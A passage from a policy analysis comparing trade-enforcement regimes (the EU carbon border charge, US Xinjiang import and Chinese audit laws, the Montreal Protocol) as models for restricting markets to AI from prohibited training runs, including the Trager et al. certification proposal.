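Suppose an Italian company imported 1,000 tonnes of hot-rolled steel coil from an Indian blast furnace in the third quarter of 2026. The border charge is based on the emissions from making the steel, minus the amount that free allowances would cover for a European producer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) sets the benchmark for those allowances at 1.370 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of this steel. In 2026 the EU still gives producers free allowances for 97.5% of the benchmark, or 1.336 tonnes, assuming no general cut to them.

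In the first version, an independent verifier has confirmed that the mill emits 2.2 tonnes per tonne of steel. The mill has also paid €10 a tonne for 400 tonnes of emissions under India's carbon market. That €4,000 is worth about 49 certificates at €82.32 each. In the second version, the importer has no verified data and uses the Indian default value, which GreenSutra's *What default values apply to Indian steel exports under CBAM?* gives as 4.28 tonnes plus a 10% mark-up.

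| | Verified data | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per tonne of steel | 2.2 t | 4.708 t |
| Emissions for 1,000 tonnes | 2,200 t | 4,708 t |
| Covered by free allowances | −1,336 t | −1,336 t |
| Indian carbon price | −49 t | none assumed |
| Certificates due | 815 | 3,372 |
| Cost | about €67,000 | about €278,000 |

The charge on the same steel is €67 per tonne with verified data and €278 without. About €35 of the difference comes from the mark-up, and most of the rest from the gap between this mill's emissions and the Indian default value.

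OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* reported a charge of €270 a tonne on a shipment of Indian coil that sold for about €430 a tonne, which matches the calculation from default emissions values at €80 a certificate. EUROMETAL's *CBAM default-value cost seen nearing €300/t, importers warn* put the charge on coil with verified emissions from cleaner Asian mills at €30 to €60 a tonne.

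Free allowances cover about 61% of the verified mill's emissions in 2026. Once they are gone in 2034, the importer would pay a carbon charge of €181 a tonne on the same steel at the same certificate price, before any deduction for a foreign carbon price.

### Why the default is so high

Importers may again choose freely between actual and default values. If the default were an average, every mill dirtier than average would withhold its figures and pay too little. The preamble to the default-values regulation, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025), therefore calls for a conservative approach that does not underestimate emissions. For most goods, the mark-up on default values rises from 10% in 2026 to 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. If a steelmaker can't identify the country that produced one of its materials, the default is the value for the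 most polluting country, so a supplier gains nothing by hiding the origin.

Even so, a mill that emits five tonnes per tonne of steel is better off not disclosing its emissions in 2026, because the Indian default is 4.708. With the 30% mark-up, the default would be 5.56, and the mill would be better off disclosing. The EU could go further by recalculating the default from the mills that had not disclosed. Each time the cleanest of them disclosed, the average for the rest would rise, giving the next cleanest a reason to disclose.

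Default values also make the charge depend partly on origin again. GreenSutra gives a default for pig iron of 2.53 tonnes from India, 1.85 from Türkiye and about 1.66 from China. A clean Indian mill that can't afford verification therefore pays for its country's average. SteelRadar reported a steel trader's complaint that the values for Taiwanese stainless steel seemed "copied from other sources", and the Commission had to correct errors in the defaults and add missing values in July 2026.

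A state could make a similar assumption about AI models whose developers keep no training records, for example that the training exceeded a computation threshold. Developers with good records would gain by producing them, and the rest would face heavier duties but would not be excluded from the market.

### Checking a foreign steelworks

The EU monitors whole plants under its own emissions trading system. It had no jurisdiction to do the same abroad, so it designed a method that assigns emissions to each product. The foreign mill calculates these emissions, and an accredited private verifier checks the figure. Verifiers must visit the site in the first year and at least once every two years after that, according to National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026).

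A foreign steel mill admits the verifier because its European customer will otherwise pay the default charge, so no European official has to enter the plant. The verifier can check emissions using invoices and fuel meters, because a blast furnace's emissions depend largely on how much coal it consumes. Electricity bills and chip rental contracts could serve a similar purpose for a training run.

Verification is still a bottleneck. SteelRadar reported a warning that verification bodies would not receive accreditation until July 2026. Maimele (2026), in *EU’s CBAM just became much tougher*, writes that South African companies and local verifiers lag behind EU expectations. Exporters in poorer countries may therefore pay default charges because nobody is available to check their figures.

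### Credit for a carbon price paid abroad

The EU deducts any carbon price that the producer has paid abroad, to avoid charging twice for the same emissions. It published the detailed rules only in November 2026. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* lists China, India, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Kingdom among the countries with recognised schemes. Importers can deduct only what the producer paid after free allowances, rebates and other compensation, and an independent certifier must confirm the amount. An importer that uses default emissions can deduct only a default carbon price set by the Commission.

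In the example, India collected €4,000 that would otherwise have gone to the EU. This gives foreign governments a reason to introduce their own carbon price, because their exporters pay the same total and the money stays at home. To keep governments from taxing only goods bound for Europe, the foreign price must apply to everything the plant makes, wherever it is sold, as Báo Mới's *EU ban hành quy định về khấu trừ giá carbon đã trả* (2026) explains.

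The EU gives credit for foreign carbon prices but not for other climate laws. If a government orders its steelworks to install cleaner furnaces, the charge on their exports falls only because their emissions do. The revised American shrimp rules were more flexible because they accepted any comparably effective programme. Carbon prices are easier to compare than other policies, but crediting only prices disadvantages countries such as the United States that have no national carbon price.

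### New carbon pricing, protest and retaliation

The Commission says the charge has promoted carbon pricing around the world, and counts 80 schemes covering about 28% of global emissions in 2025. But many of them are older than the charge. South Korea's carbon market opened in 2015, and the British and Chinese national markets in 2021. Much of the recent growth in coverage came from China's extension of its market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. The choice of industries suggests European influence, although China had planned a wider market for years.

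Türkiye, one of the largest sources of goods subject to the charge, is the clearest case of its influence on carbon pricing abroad. It passed a climate law in July 2025 and issued rules for an emissions trading system in August 2026. Hergüner Bilgen Üçer's *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026) explains that plants emitting more than 50,000 tonnes a year will have to trade allowances, while smaller ones need only measure and report their emissions. The Turkish government has its own climate target and might have acted eventually without the charge, but the charge probably influenced the timing and the choice of a carbon market. Elsewhere the charge seems to have sped up or widened existing plans. The Commission's figures do not show how many schemes would exist without it.

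Governments have also objected to the charge. Jones Day's *The CBAM Definitive Phase* (2026) reports that some trading partners regard it as protectionist. Maimele calculates that the charge and its proposed extension would affect about 30% of South Africa's exports to the EU. Russia opened a WTO complaint in May 2025, which would raise the same Article XX questions as the shrimp ban.

No government seems to have ordered its companies to boycott the charge the way China did in the aviation dispute. Such an order would achieve little, because the EU importer owes the money and a foreign government can't forbid it to pay. A government could forbid its steelworks to share their data, but the importer would then use the default value and probably look for another supplier.

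### Resource shuffling

Suppose a company owns two mills that each make a million tonnes of steel a year. One melts scrap in electric furnaces and emits 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, while the other uses a blast furnace and emits 2.2 tonnes. Together they emit 2.5 million tonnes a year. The EU buys 500,000 tonnes of steel a year, half from each mill, and making that steel emits 625,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

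The company can send Europe only the steel made from scrap and sell more blast-furnace steel elsewhere. The emissions embedded in its European sales fall by 76%, to 150,000 tonnes, but the two mills still emit 2.5 million tonnes. This practice, called resource shuffling, is profitable because the importer would owe about €19 a tonne on the scrap-based steel and €71 on the blast-furnace steel, even though scrap-based steel has a much lower benchmark for free allowances.

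The likely size of the effect is uncertain. The nearest estimate comes from a trade model in *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025), which divides the change in emissions embedded in European imports into cleaner production and changes in who supplies whom. The second part accounts for more than half of the change in every scenario. It includes cases where a cleaner company wins business from a dirtier one, so it does not measure shuffling directly, but it suggests that much of the apparent improvement could come from redirected trade.

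Early evidence from India fits either explanation. A study quoted by the Commission found that steel exporters with emissions near or below the EU average kept their sales to Europe steady and raised prices by 2% to 3%, while high-emission exporters' prices fell by about 9%. The charge seemed to favour cleaner companies before anyone had to pay it. But the study doesn't establish whether any mill reduced its emissions or where the dirtier steel went.

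The Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the member states' June negotiating position, would act against "harmful" shuffling. It defines this as deliberately sending the EU the cleanest output from several sites, with no plan to clean up the rest and no comparable carbon price. The Commission would list the goods and countries where the risk is high. Importers of those goods would have to show that no harmful shuffling had occurred or use the default value. This would extend the rule from the steel in the shipment to the company's other mills, and importers could struggle to prove what a supplier intended.

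An AI developer could shuffle more easily than a steelmaker, because large developers already have several models and could keep selling an older one in State A.

### The position in late 2026

Importers of no more than 50 tonnes of the covered metals, cement and fertilisers a year are exempt. The exemption covers about 90% of importers, but the rest account for 99% of the emissions. Anyone who exceeds the limit owes the charge on the whole year's imports. Goods from Iceland and Norway, which belong to the EU's emissions trading system, are also exempt. Both countries will apply the charge at their own borders from January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone*.

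Larger trading partners have sought concessions in trade talks. In its August 2025 joint statement with the United States, the EU promised to work on further flexibility for American companies. The Indian government says its trade agreement with the EU, concluded in January 2026, entitles India to any flexibility the EU gives another country. If that promise holds, a concession to the United States would be worth more to India, because India exports far more steel to Europe than the United States does. The EU and the United Kingdom also agreed to negotiate a link between their carbon markets, which could exempt British goods from the charge.

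The Commission has proposed extending the charge by 2028 to hundreds of products made largely of steel or aluminium, such as washing machines and car parts. Otherwise manufacturers could avoid the charge by making these products abroad and importing them. The member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on this extension and on the rules against shuffling.

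## American rules on Xinjiang goods and Chinese audits

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 created a presumption that goods from Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, involve forced labour. An American importer that can't document where its cotton came from may lose the whole shipment, whereas a steel importer without verified emissions data can pay the EU's default charge and keep its steel. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, a company may lose American trading in its shares if American inspectors can't examine its auditor.

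Congress wrote both laws because the evidence it wanted was in China and the Chinese government would not let American officials see it. Less than two years after the audit law passed, China let American officials see the auditors' files, but they still can't inspect factories in Xinjiang.

### A presumption in place of an inspection

American law already prohibited imports made with forced labour. Under that older rule, US Customs and Border Protection can hold goods on reasonable suspicion, but it first needs some evidence against a producer. The US government accuses China of interning Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang and moving them into factory work through state labour programmes. China denies this and describes the programmes as training and poverty relief. Evidence from Xinjiang was hard to get, and in 2020 several large auditing firms stopped inspecting labour conditions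 there because they could not work freely.

The 2021 Act, which took effect in June 2022, reversed the burden of proof for goods made "wholly or in part" in Xinjiang or by a company on a government list. National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … the New CBP Supply Chain* warns that even a minor component can keep out an entire shipment. The rule is process-based in purpose, because Congress objected to how producers treat their workers. But customs officers mostly check where the inputs came from and who made them, so in practice it works like an origin-based condition.

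As Mondaq's *New Compliance Tools* explains, an importer can try to show that its supply chain has no link to Xinjiang or to a listed company, or it can concede the link and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody in the chain used forced labour. American courts treat this standard as stricter than the ordinary civil test of "more likely than not" but less strict than the criminal one. To meet it for a Xinjiang factory, an importer would need workers who could speak without fear and someone independent to interview them. The second option is therefore close to useless for goods that do come from the region, so in effect the Act bans Xinjiang inputs and requires importers to trace all others.

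### One shipment of shirts

Suppose an American retailer imports shirts from a factory in Vietnam, which bought the fabric from a mill in eastern China. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) suspects that the mill used Xinjiang cotton, which is reasonable because the region grows most of China's cotton. CBP's June 2026 guidance gives the retailer 30 days to respond. The retailer must submit its evidence through an online portal, which became mandatory for these requests in January 2026, according to CBP's *Launch of the Forced Labor Portal*.

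To prove its claim that the cotton is Australian, the retailer needs records that follow it from the farm through the spinner, the weaver and the sewing factory to these particular shirts. Sworn statements alone are not enough, and neither are redacted or untranslated documents. Customs rejects a submission with a gap at even one supplier, according to Mondaq's *CBP Just Rewrote The Forced Labor Rulebook*, so the submission fails if the spinner bought from ten merchants and only nine send complete records. Meanwhile, the retailer usually pays for storage, and customs may require a bond of three times the value of the goods, here $600,000.

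If customs had stopped the same shirts under the older forced labour law, the retailer would have had three months. If customs had already determined that the cotton came from Xinjiang, it would have refused the shirts at once, and the retailer would have had 180 days to protest or to export or destroy them.

A refusal may therefore mean only that a cotton merchant did not answer an email, and it does not establish that anyone was forced to work. This is a drawback of sparing the government an investigation it can't carry out.

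### What the enforcement figures show

Importers now get stopped shipments released much less often than they did at first. Kharon's *CBP Releases Latest Figures on Forced Labor Enforcement* reports that by early December 2023 customs had reviewed over 6,000 shipments, released about 2,700 and refused about 2,500, with the rest pending. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) put the release rate at about 6.5% for the fiscal year ending in September 2025. Customs stopped about 7,325 shipments that year, over 50% more than the year before.

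The totals published in 2026 are hard to reconcile. Holland & Knight (2026) counts 17,651 detained shipments from October 2024 to April 2026, of which customs refused 10,959. A government statement in Tulsa Today's *Uyghur Forced Labor Act Adds* (2026) gives more than 24,300 refusals since the Act became law, more than the number of shipments that Troutman says customs had reviewed by early 2026.

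| Source | Period | Shipments | Value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharon | June 2022 to early December 2023 | over 6,000 reviewed | over $2 billion | about $330,000 |
| Troutman Pepper Locke | June 2022 to early 2026 | over 18,000 reviewed | about $3.81 billion | about $212,000 |
| Holland & Knight | October 2024 to April 2026 | 17,651 detained | $294.76 million | about $17,000 |
| Tulsa Today | December 2021 to July 2026 | over 24,300 refused | nearly $1 billion | about $41,000 |

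Judging by the averages, the later counts seem to include many small shipments that the earlier ones left out, though none of the sources explains the difference. Smaller shipments might also account for part of the fall in releases, because few importers would pay lawyers to get a $17,000 shipment released.

The value of goods caught by enforcement has fallen by 86%. Customs stopped goods worth $483 million from October to December 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Updates Forced Labor Enforcement Statistics*, and flagged $69.16 million in the same months of 2025, according to Miller (2026) in *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard*. Importers may have dropped their riskiest suppliers, and tariffs reduced trade with China in general. Customs may also have been checking less closely. The Capitol Forum's *Trump's U.S. Customs Border Patrol Reduced Policing Forced Labor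 Violations* found that the number of stopped shipments fell by 40% between March and July compared with the year before, and linked this to the agency's work on tariffs. The figures can't separate these causes, because fewer Xinjiang goods and fewer inspections would both lower the total.

On 31 July 2026 the US government added 43 companies to the list, the first additions under the second Trump administration and the most ever made at once, bringing the total to 187 (*US bars imports from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor* (2026)). It added the genomics companies BGI Genomics, MGI Tech and BGI Group on 29 October, according to Newsroom America.

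### Rerouting and separate supply chains

Many of the goods that customs stops arrive from countries other than China. Kharon reported that in 2023 Vietnam accounted for 34% of inspected shipments, the same share as China. Passing through a second country therefore does not put goods beyond the Act's reach, but the figure is weak evidence of deliberate rerouting. Vietnamese factories bought Chinese fabric and components long before the Act, and inspection figures don't measure how much got past customs.

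Tests of the goods provide better evidence of evasion. In 2024 two American companies, Stratum Reservoir and Applied DNA Sciences, reported traces of Xinjiang cotton in 19% of the products they had sampled from retailers in the United States and elsewhere. Both companies sell such tests, so they have a commercial interest in the result, and because the sample included foreign shops, it doesn't show how much of the cotton entered the United States. But the finding fits what one would expect, since merchants can blend and relabel cotton several times before it reaches a sewing factory.

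The solar industry has split its production more openly. Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University found in 2023 that several large manufacturers had set up supply lines without Xinjiang inputs for the American market while continuing to use those inputs in panels for other countries. Xinjiang's share of the world's polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, fell from about 45% in 2020 to about 35% in 2022. World production roughly doubled in those years, so the region's output probably still grew. The Act appears to have affected American purchases much more than Xinjiang's production.

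### Auditors that nobody could inspect

After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Foreign auditors of such companies must also register with it, and it inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. Inspectors read the auditors' working papers, which record what the auditors checked and why they accepted a company's accounts.

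China was the outlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). In 2009 its securities regulator restricted what American regulators could examine, arguing that the papers might contain state secrets. The two sides agreed in 2013 to share documents for individual investigations, but the board complained that the agreement achieved little. Chinese companies kept raising money in New York. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on the Nasdaq, admitted that employees had invented about $300 million of sales, and Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act by the end of that year.

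Under the Act, the board determines whether a foreign government is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, then identifies every listed company that uses one of those firms. The original text banned trading in a company's shares in the United States, both on exchanges and in private deals between brokers, once the company had been identified three years in a row.

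In December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) determined that Chinese authorities were blocking its inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong. Fifteen audit firms there had signed the accounts of 191 listed companies, worth about $1.9 trillion. The SEC began naming companies in March 2022, and the SEC's *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* now lists more than 170, including Alibaba, Baidu and PetroChina. If the SEC had identified companies once a year, the first trading bans would have come in 2024.

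### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

On 26 August 2022 the board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Under the agreement, the board alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine. Its inspectors would see complete working papers with nothing blacked out, and could keep what they needed. They could also question anyone who had worked on the audits.

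After the agreement was signed, the board tested it by carrying out inspections. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) says the board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, from September to November, to inspect KPMG Huazhen, which is based in mainland China, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The board deliberately chose audits of the kinds that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies, and did not tell the firms or the authorities which ones until after the agreement.

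Inspectors started with five audits and added three as they learned more, one of them after a firm disclosed new information on the first day. They requested two batches of documents to test whether these would leave the country on time, and both did. On 15 December 2022 the board withdrew its findings against China and Hong Kong. Two weeks later President Biden signed an amendment that shortened the three years to two.

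Nicodemus reported in the trade publication Compliance Week that the inspectors found serious defects in seven of the eight audits. Such a defect means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, but it does not prove that the accounts were false. The eight audits were also picked partly for their risk, so they are weak evidence about the average Chinese audit, and the board described its preliminary findings as typical of first inspections elsewhere. Before these inspections, however, nobody outside China could have found these defects.

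The access has also led to penalties. In November 2023 the board fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, in cases that included cheating on internal training exams. In July 2025 it revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm, partly over its audit work for Luckin (Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025)).

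No finding against China is now in effect, and the board has to reconsider the question at least once a year. However, American officials are less confident than they were in 2022. *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China that October. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that he watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the securities regulator's chairman in Beijing, on the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the trip as an effort to sustain the agreement.

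### Why China opened the auditors' files

The board credits the Act for its access. The board has an interest in pleasing the Congress that passed the law, but the timing supports its claim. More than a decade of talks had produced no inspections, and China began handing over documents for three investigations in April 2022, weeks after the SEC named the first companies.

The threatened loss was large and fell on people the Chinese government cared about. It was well below $1.9 trillion, because a company barred from New York would still have its business, and many could move their investors to Hong Kong. Chinese shares in New York dropped sharply in March 2022. On 16 March the vice-premier Liu He promised support for overseas listings, and an index of Chinese companies traded in America rose by about a third in one day. Other worries, including the war in Ukraine, were also depressing the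 shares, but Beijing had reason to think that the dispute was costing its largest private companies money long before any ban.

The deadline mattered because American negotiators could not extend it. Once the board had made its finding, the SEC had to identify the companies and count the years. A regulator that sets its own deadline can move it when talks are going well, and the other side knows this. The Senate had also voted in June 2021 to shorten the required number of years, so China had to plan for bans in 2023 as well as 2024. The board still decided what counted as complete access, but it had published its criteria in advance and could not easily lower them.

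China could meet the American demand for audit inspections without changing any policy it valued. It had to revise its rules on audit papers, but it did not have to change how it ran its economy or admit wrongdoing. In April 2022 it proposed dropping the requirement that Chinese officials lead inspections on its territory. If the inspectors found bad work, the blame fell on KPMG or PricewaterhouseCoopers. China's regulator arranged the interviews and transferred the documents, so the government kept a visible role. China could also limit what later inspections would reveal, because state-controlled companies could leave American exchanges. Two weeks before the agreement on inspections, five large ones, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

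A government would look at a request to inspect a training run in much the same way, asking what the inspectors might find and who would take the blame.

Access to Chinese audits obtained by threatening a trading ban lasts only as long as the threat does. If China stopped cooperating, the board could make a new finding immediately, but the SEC would still have to identify a company for two consecutive years before banning trading in its shares. The threat also weakens as Chinese companies move their listings to Hong Kong.

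### Why the Xinjiang law did not bring in inspectors

China could satisfy the audit law by letting American inspectors see audit papers, but Congress offered no similar exchange over Xinjiang. Even if the Chinese government admitted American inspectors to every cotton mill in the region, the presumption of forced labour would remain, and each importer would still have to rebut it shipment by shipment. The import restrictions end after eight years, in December 2029, or earlier if the president determines that China has ended mass internment, forced labour and other gross abuses of Uyghurs and other minorities. To have them lifted early, Beijing would have to give up a policy that it defends as necessary for security and denies is abusive.

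Inspections could also find evidence of forced labour in a state programme, which would support the American government's accusation of genocide, whereas a poor audit embarrasses an accounting firm. Even if China agreed to inspections, inspectors would have trouble trusting interviews, a problem that audit working papers do not have, because workers who fear detention may say they are happy.

The cost of refusing inspections is also much lower. Customs has blocked goods worth nearly $1 billion since the Act became law, while the United States imported more than $400 billion of Chinese goods in 2024. This comparison omits orders that importers never placed, which are probably the larger loss. But Xinjiang's producers can sell to the rest of China or to other countries, and a manufacturer in eastern China can buy its cotton elsewhere for American orders. No single company faces a date on which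 it will lose all its American customers unless Beijing changes course, so few have a reason to lobby for inspections.

Beijing has made it harder to collect evidence about Xinjiang supply chains. In December 2023 it sanctioned Kharon, whose research on those supply chains American companies and officials use. In February 2025 it put PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, on its list of "unreliable" foreign companies after accusing it of boycotting Xinjiang cotton. National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026) lists new regulations on supply-chain security and against foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction. A Chinese supplier may now get into trouble at home for answering an American customer's questions, but the customer can lose its shipment if the supplier doesn't answer.

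## Proposals to close markets to models from prohibited training

Under the American audit law, regulators judged China as a whole instead of individual auditors, which put pressure on Beijing through the companies that wanted to stay listed in New York. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), written by academics, policy researchers and Microsoft staff, proposed something similar for AI. An international body should certify countries whose regulators meet agreed safety standards, it suggested, and certified countries should refuse AI from everywhere else.

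### Certifying states instead of developers

The proposed International AI Organization would write minimum standards with national regulators and industry. It would then check whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them.

To be certified, for example, a country might have to require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations (a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk), for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent chips to an unlicensed developer or for an unlicensed project. A regulator in a certified country could therefore stop a training run before it produced a model.

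The main reason for certifying states is to protect secrets. An inspector who checks a frontier model may learn how the developer built it, and Trager and colleagues cite the belief that some countries used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to obtain nuclear secrets. Under their plan, American regulators would inspect American developers, and the international body would inspect the regulators. A small country without the expertise could ask the body to monitor its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself.

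This leaves the body dependent on regulators who may want their own industry to win. It also only partly solves the secrecy problem, because the people who write the standards need to know something about the newest training methods.

The plan in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* excludes AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, because Trager, Kreps and Harack expect such systems to need separate rules. If State B's army took over a halted training run, certification would not apply to that run.

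### Why a country would join

Members would allow the import or sale of relevant AI products only if every country in the supply chain was certified. They might also refuse to export chips to uncertified countries. If most large markets did this, a country that wanted to sell AI abroad would have a strong reason to regulate its developers and apply for a certificate.

Trade penalties usually suffer from a free-rider problem, because a state that stops trading with a rule-breaker loses money while every other state shares the benefit. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification, so a member that kept buying models from an uncertified state could lose its own certificate and, with it, access to the other members' markets.

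They admit that this stronger version would be harder to launch. If a large market left, other members might stop enforcing the rules too.

They also cite a 2022 review of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that trade measures make agreements more effective. The review found that treaties about trade and finance usually achieved their aims and that most others did not. This is mainly evidence about how a treaty's subject relates to its success. It doesn't show that adding a trade penalty to a safety treaty would make that treaty more effective, although the review did identify enforcement as the one design choice that might improve the other treaties.

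The larger difficulty is the order in which countries join. American and Chinese companies train most of the leading models, so a group without both countries would at first deny itself many of the best products, while outsiders would lose little. The incentive to join becomes strong only once the group is large. Trager and colleagues accept that a small group may have to start, but they don't explain how it would last through the early years.

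### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The plan borrows from three existing systems. In aviation, ICAO audits each country's safety oversight and publishes the results, but it can't impose penalties, so national regulators do. In May 2021, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico for falling short of ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023.

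The International Maritime Organization audits countries in a similar way. If a country falls short, other countries' ports may inspect, detain or turn away its ships. The Financial Action Task Force reviews national laws against money laundering and puts countries that perform poorly on "grey" and "black" lists, which make banks more cautious about dealing with them.

Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the task force's recommendations in 2022, compared with 36% in 2012. This suggests that governments change their laws because of the lists. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can easily measure whether money laundering has fallen. They also point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite enormous growth in passengers. Better aircraft, engines and navigation must account for much of that improvement.

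Every airliner and merchant ship is on a national register, so under these systems an official at the airport or dock can look up its nationality. AI regulators would lack this advantage because a model's weights carry no mark of nationality.

Judging whole countries also penalises careful companies in badly regulated countries, as happened to the Mexican airlines. WTO judges criticised the United States for refusing shrimp caught with the right device in uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues think the import rules they propose would probably survive a trade dispute because they would follow internationally agreed standards, but that argument is weaker if State B had no part in setting those standards.

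One answer would be to let a developer in an uncertified country invite inspectors and earn market access on its own. Trager and colleagues consider making foreign firms accept direct monitoring as a condition of trade, though mainly as an extra requirement. They expect other states to attack this as "extraterritorial". The condition would be territorial extension by Scott's definition, because it would affect only firms that wanted to trade with the members.

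### AI that leaves no trace in the product

The proposed import standard would apply to any AI used to develop a product, not just to models contained in the product. Suppose a Korean company makes a washing machine, and one of its suppliers used a coding assistant from uncertified State B to write the software for the water pump. The finished machine contains ordinary software, so a customs officer could take it apart and find nothing connecting it to State B.

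The problem grows with the number of suppliers. If the machine has parts from 60 companies, and there is a 2% chance that each used a forbidden model, the chance that none did is 0.98^60, or about 30%. About 70% of such machines would therefore break the rule, even though 98% of suppliers obeyed it. The real share could be much higher if the forbidden model were free to download, as many Chinese models are.

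Trager and colleagues recognise that a regulator working alone would find it nearly impossible to understand AI products from global supply chains. They propose that regulators rely on each other's standards, so that a certificate from Korea would replace an inspection of every Korean supplier. They also mention chain-of-custody records, which sustainable forestry schemes use, and techniques for marking digital files. But a mark on a digital file would not carry over to a pump designed with its help, and employees may not remember which chatbot they asked.

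A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. Members could bar access to the forbidden model and products that run it, but allow goods that were only designed with it. Trager and colleagues leave room for this by referring at one point to "relevant" AI products. But this rule would miss a developer that used its model internally and sold only the results.

Some of the group have since focused on checking the training itself. In 2025 Harack, Trager and others published a long study of how states could verify each other's compliance with AI agreements. They considered verification feasible in principle but said governments would first have to fund further research.

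### What the ozone treaty banned

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best test of this kind of trade ban. Refrigerators and aerosol sprays used chlorofluorocarbons, and factories used a related solvent to clean circuit boards. To keep production from moving to countries that had not joined, Article 4 restricted trade with them.

| What crosses the border | Rule for non-members under the ozone treaty | Nearest equivalent in AI |
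|---|---|---|
| The chemical | Import ban from 1990 | Access to a forbidden model or its weights |
| A product containing it, such as a refrigerator | Import ban on a list of products agreed in 1991 | A phone or car that runs the model |
| A product made with it but not containing it, such as a circuit board | No ban, because members found it unfeasible in 1993 | A washing machine whose software the model wrote |

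The members needed several meetings to make the first two bans work. UNEP's *Report of the Fifth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1990) records that officials met in Nairobi that December to draw up the list of products and discuss problems such as free-trade zones, where goods can pass through a country without entering its customs territory.

The treaty required members to decide by 1994 whether they could also ban goods made with the chemicals. After a panel of technical experts studied the question, the members concluded in November 1993 that such a ban was "not feasible" at that stage, according to UNEP's *Decision V/17*. They asked the panel to review the matter at regular intervals.

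The decision doesn't give reasons, but they are easy to guess from the circuit board example. An inspector can test the gas in a refrigerator, but the solvent used to clean a circuit board evaporates, so the inspector has to take the manufacturer's word for how it was cleaned. The ban would also have affected less and less trade as more countries joined.

A tax was an alternative to a ban. From 1990 the United States taxed imports, including electronics, according to the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals used to make them. Importers could prove the actual amount or use the standard amount listed for that type of product. If neither was available, the tax was 1% of the product's value. The EU's carbon border charge now uses the same method on a much larger scale. Small errors in these estimates make a tax slightly unfair, but they would make a ban exclude the wrong goods.

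A government could charge a fee on products from companies that can't document which AI models they used. That would be a strange response to a training run the government considered catastrophic, because the developer could pay the fee and continue.

### Did the trade ban bring countries in?

Every country had joined the ozone treaty by 2009. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental agreements, attributes much of this to the treaty's trade restrictions. Once enough large markets had joined, a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers, so each new member gave the remaining countries another reason to join.

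South Korea is the usual example of a country that joined the Montreal Protocol under pressure from its trade restrictions. It had its own CFC industry and exported refrigerators, cars and electronics to member countries, and it joined in 1992. When members extended the restrictions to countries that had not ratified the 1990 London Amendment, which covered more chemicals, Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey asked for more time to complete ratification, according to UNEP's *Decision V/3*. The requests suggest that the restrictions mattered to these countries too. But they had already decided to ratify, so the requests are better evidence that the restrictions affected the timing than that they affected the decision.

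The effect of the trade ban is hard to separate from other causes. In 1990 the richer members set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined over the next two years. Developing countries also had ten extra years to meet the limits. Large chemical companies were already developing replacements that they hoped to sell. The trade ban probably worked because joining was easy and staying out was unpleasant. A country that gave up frontier AI would lose far more than one that changed the gas in its refrigerators, unless the members shared the technology. Trager and colleagues recommend that the new organisation, or another one, arrange this.

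The ozone treaty also avoided one fault of strict certification by letting members trade with a country that had not joined if that country showed them it was keeping to the treaty's limits.

### Draft treaties against superintelligence

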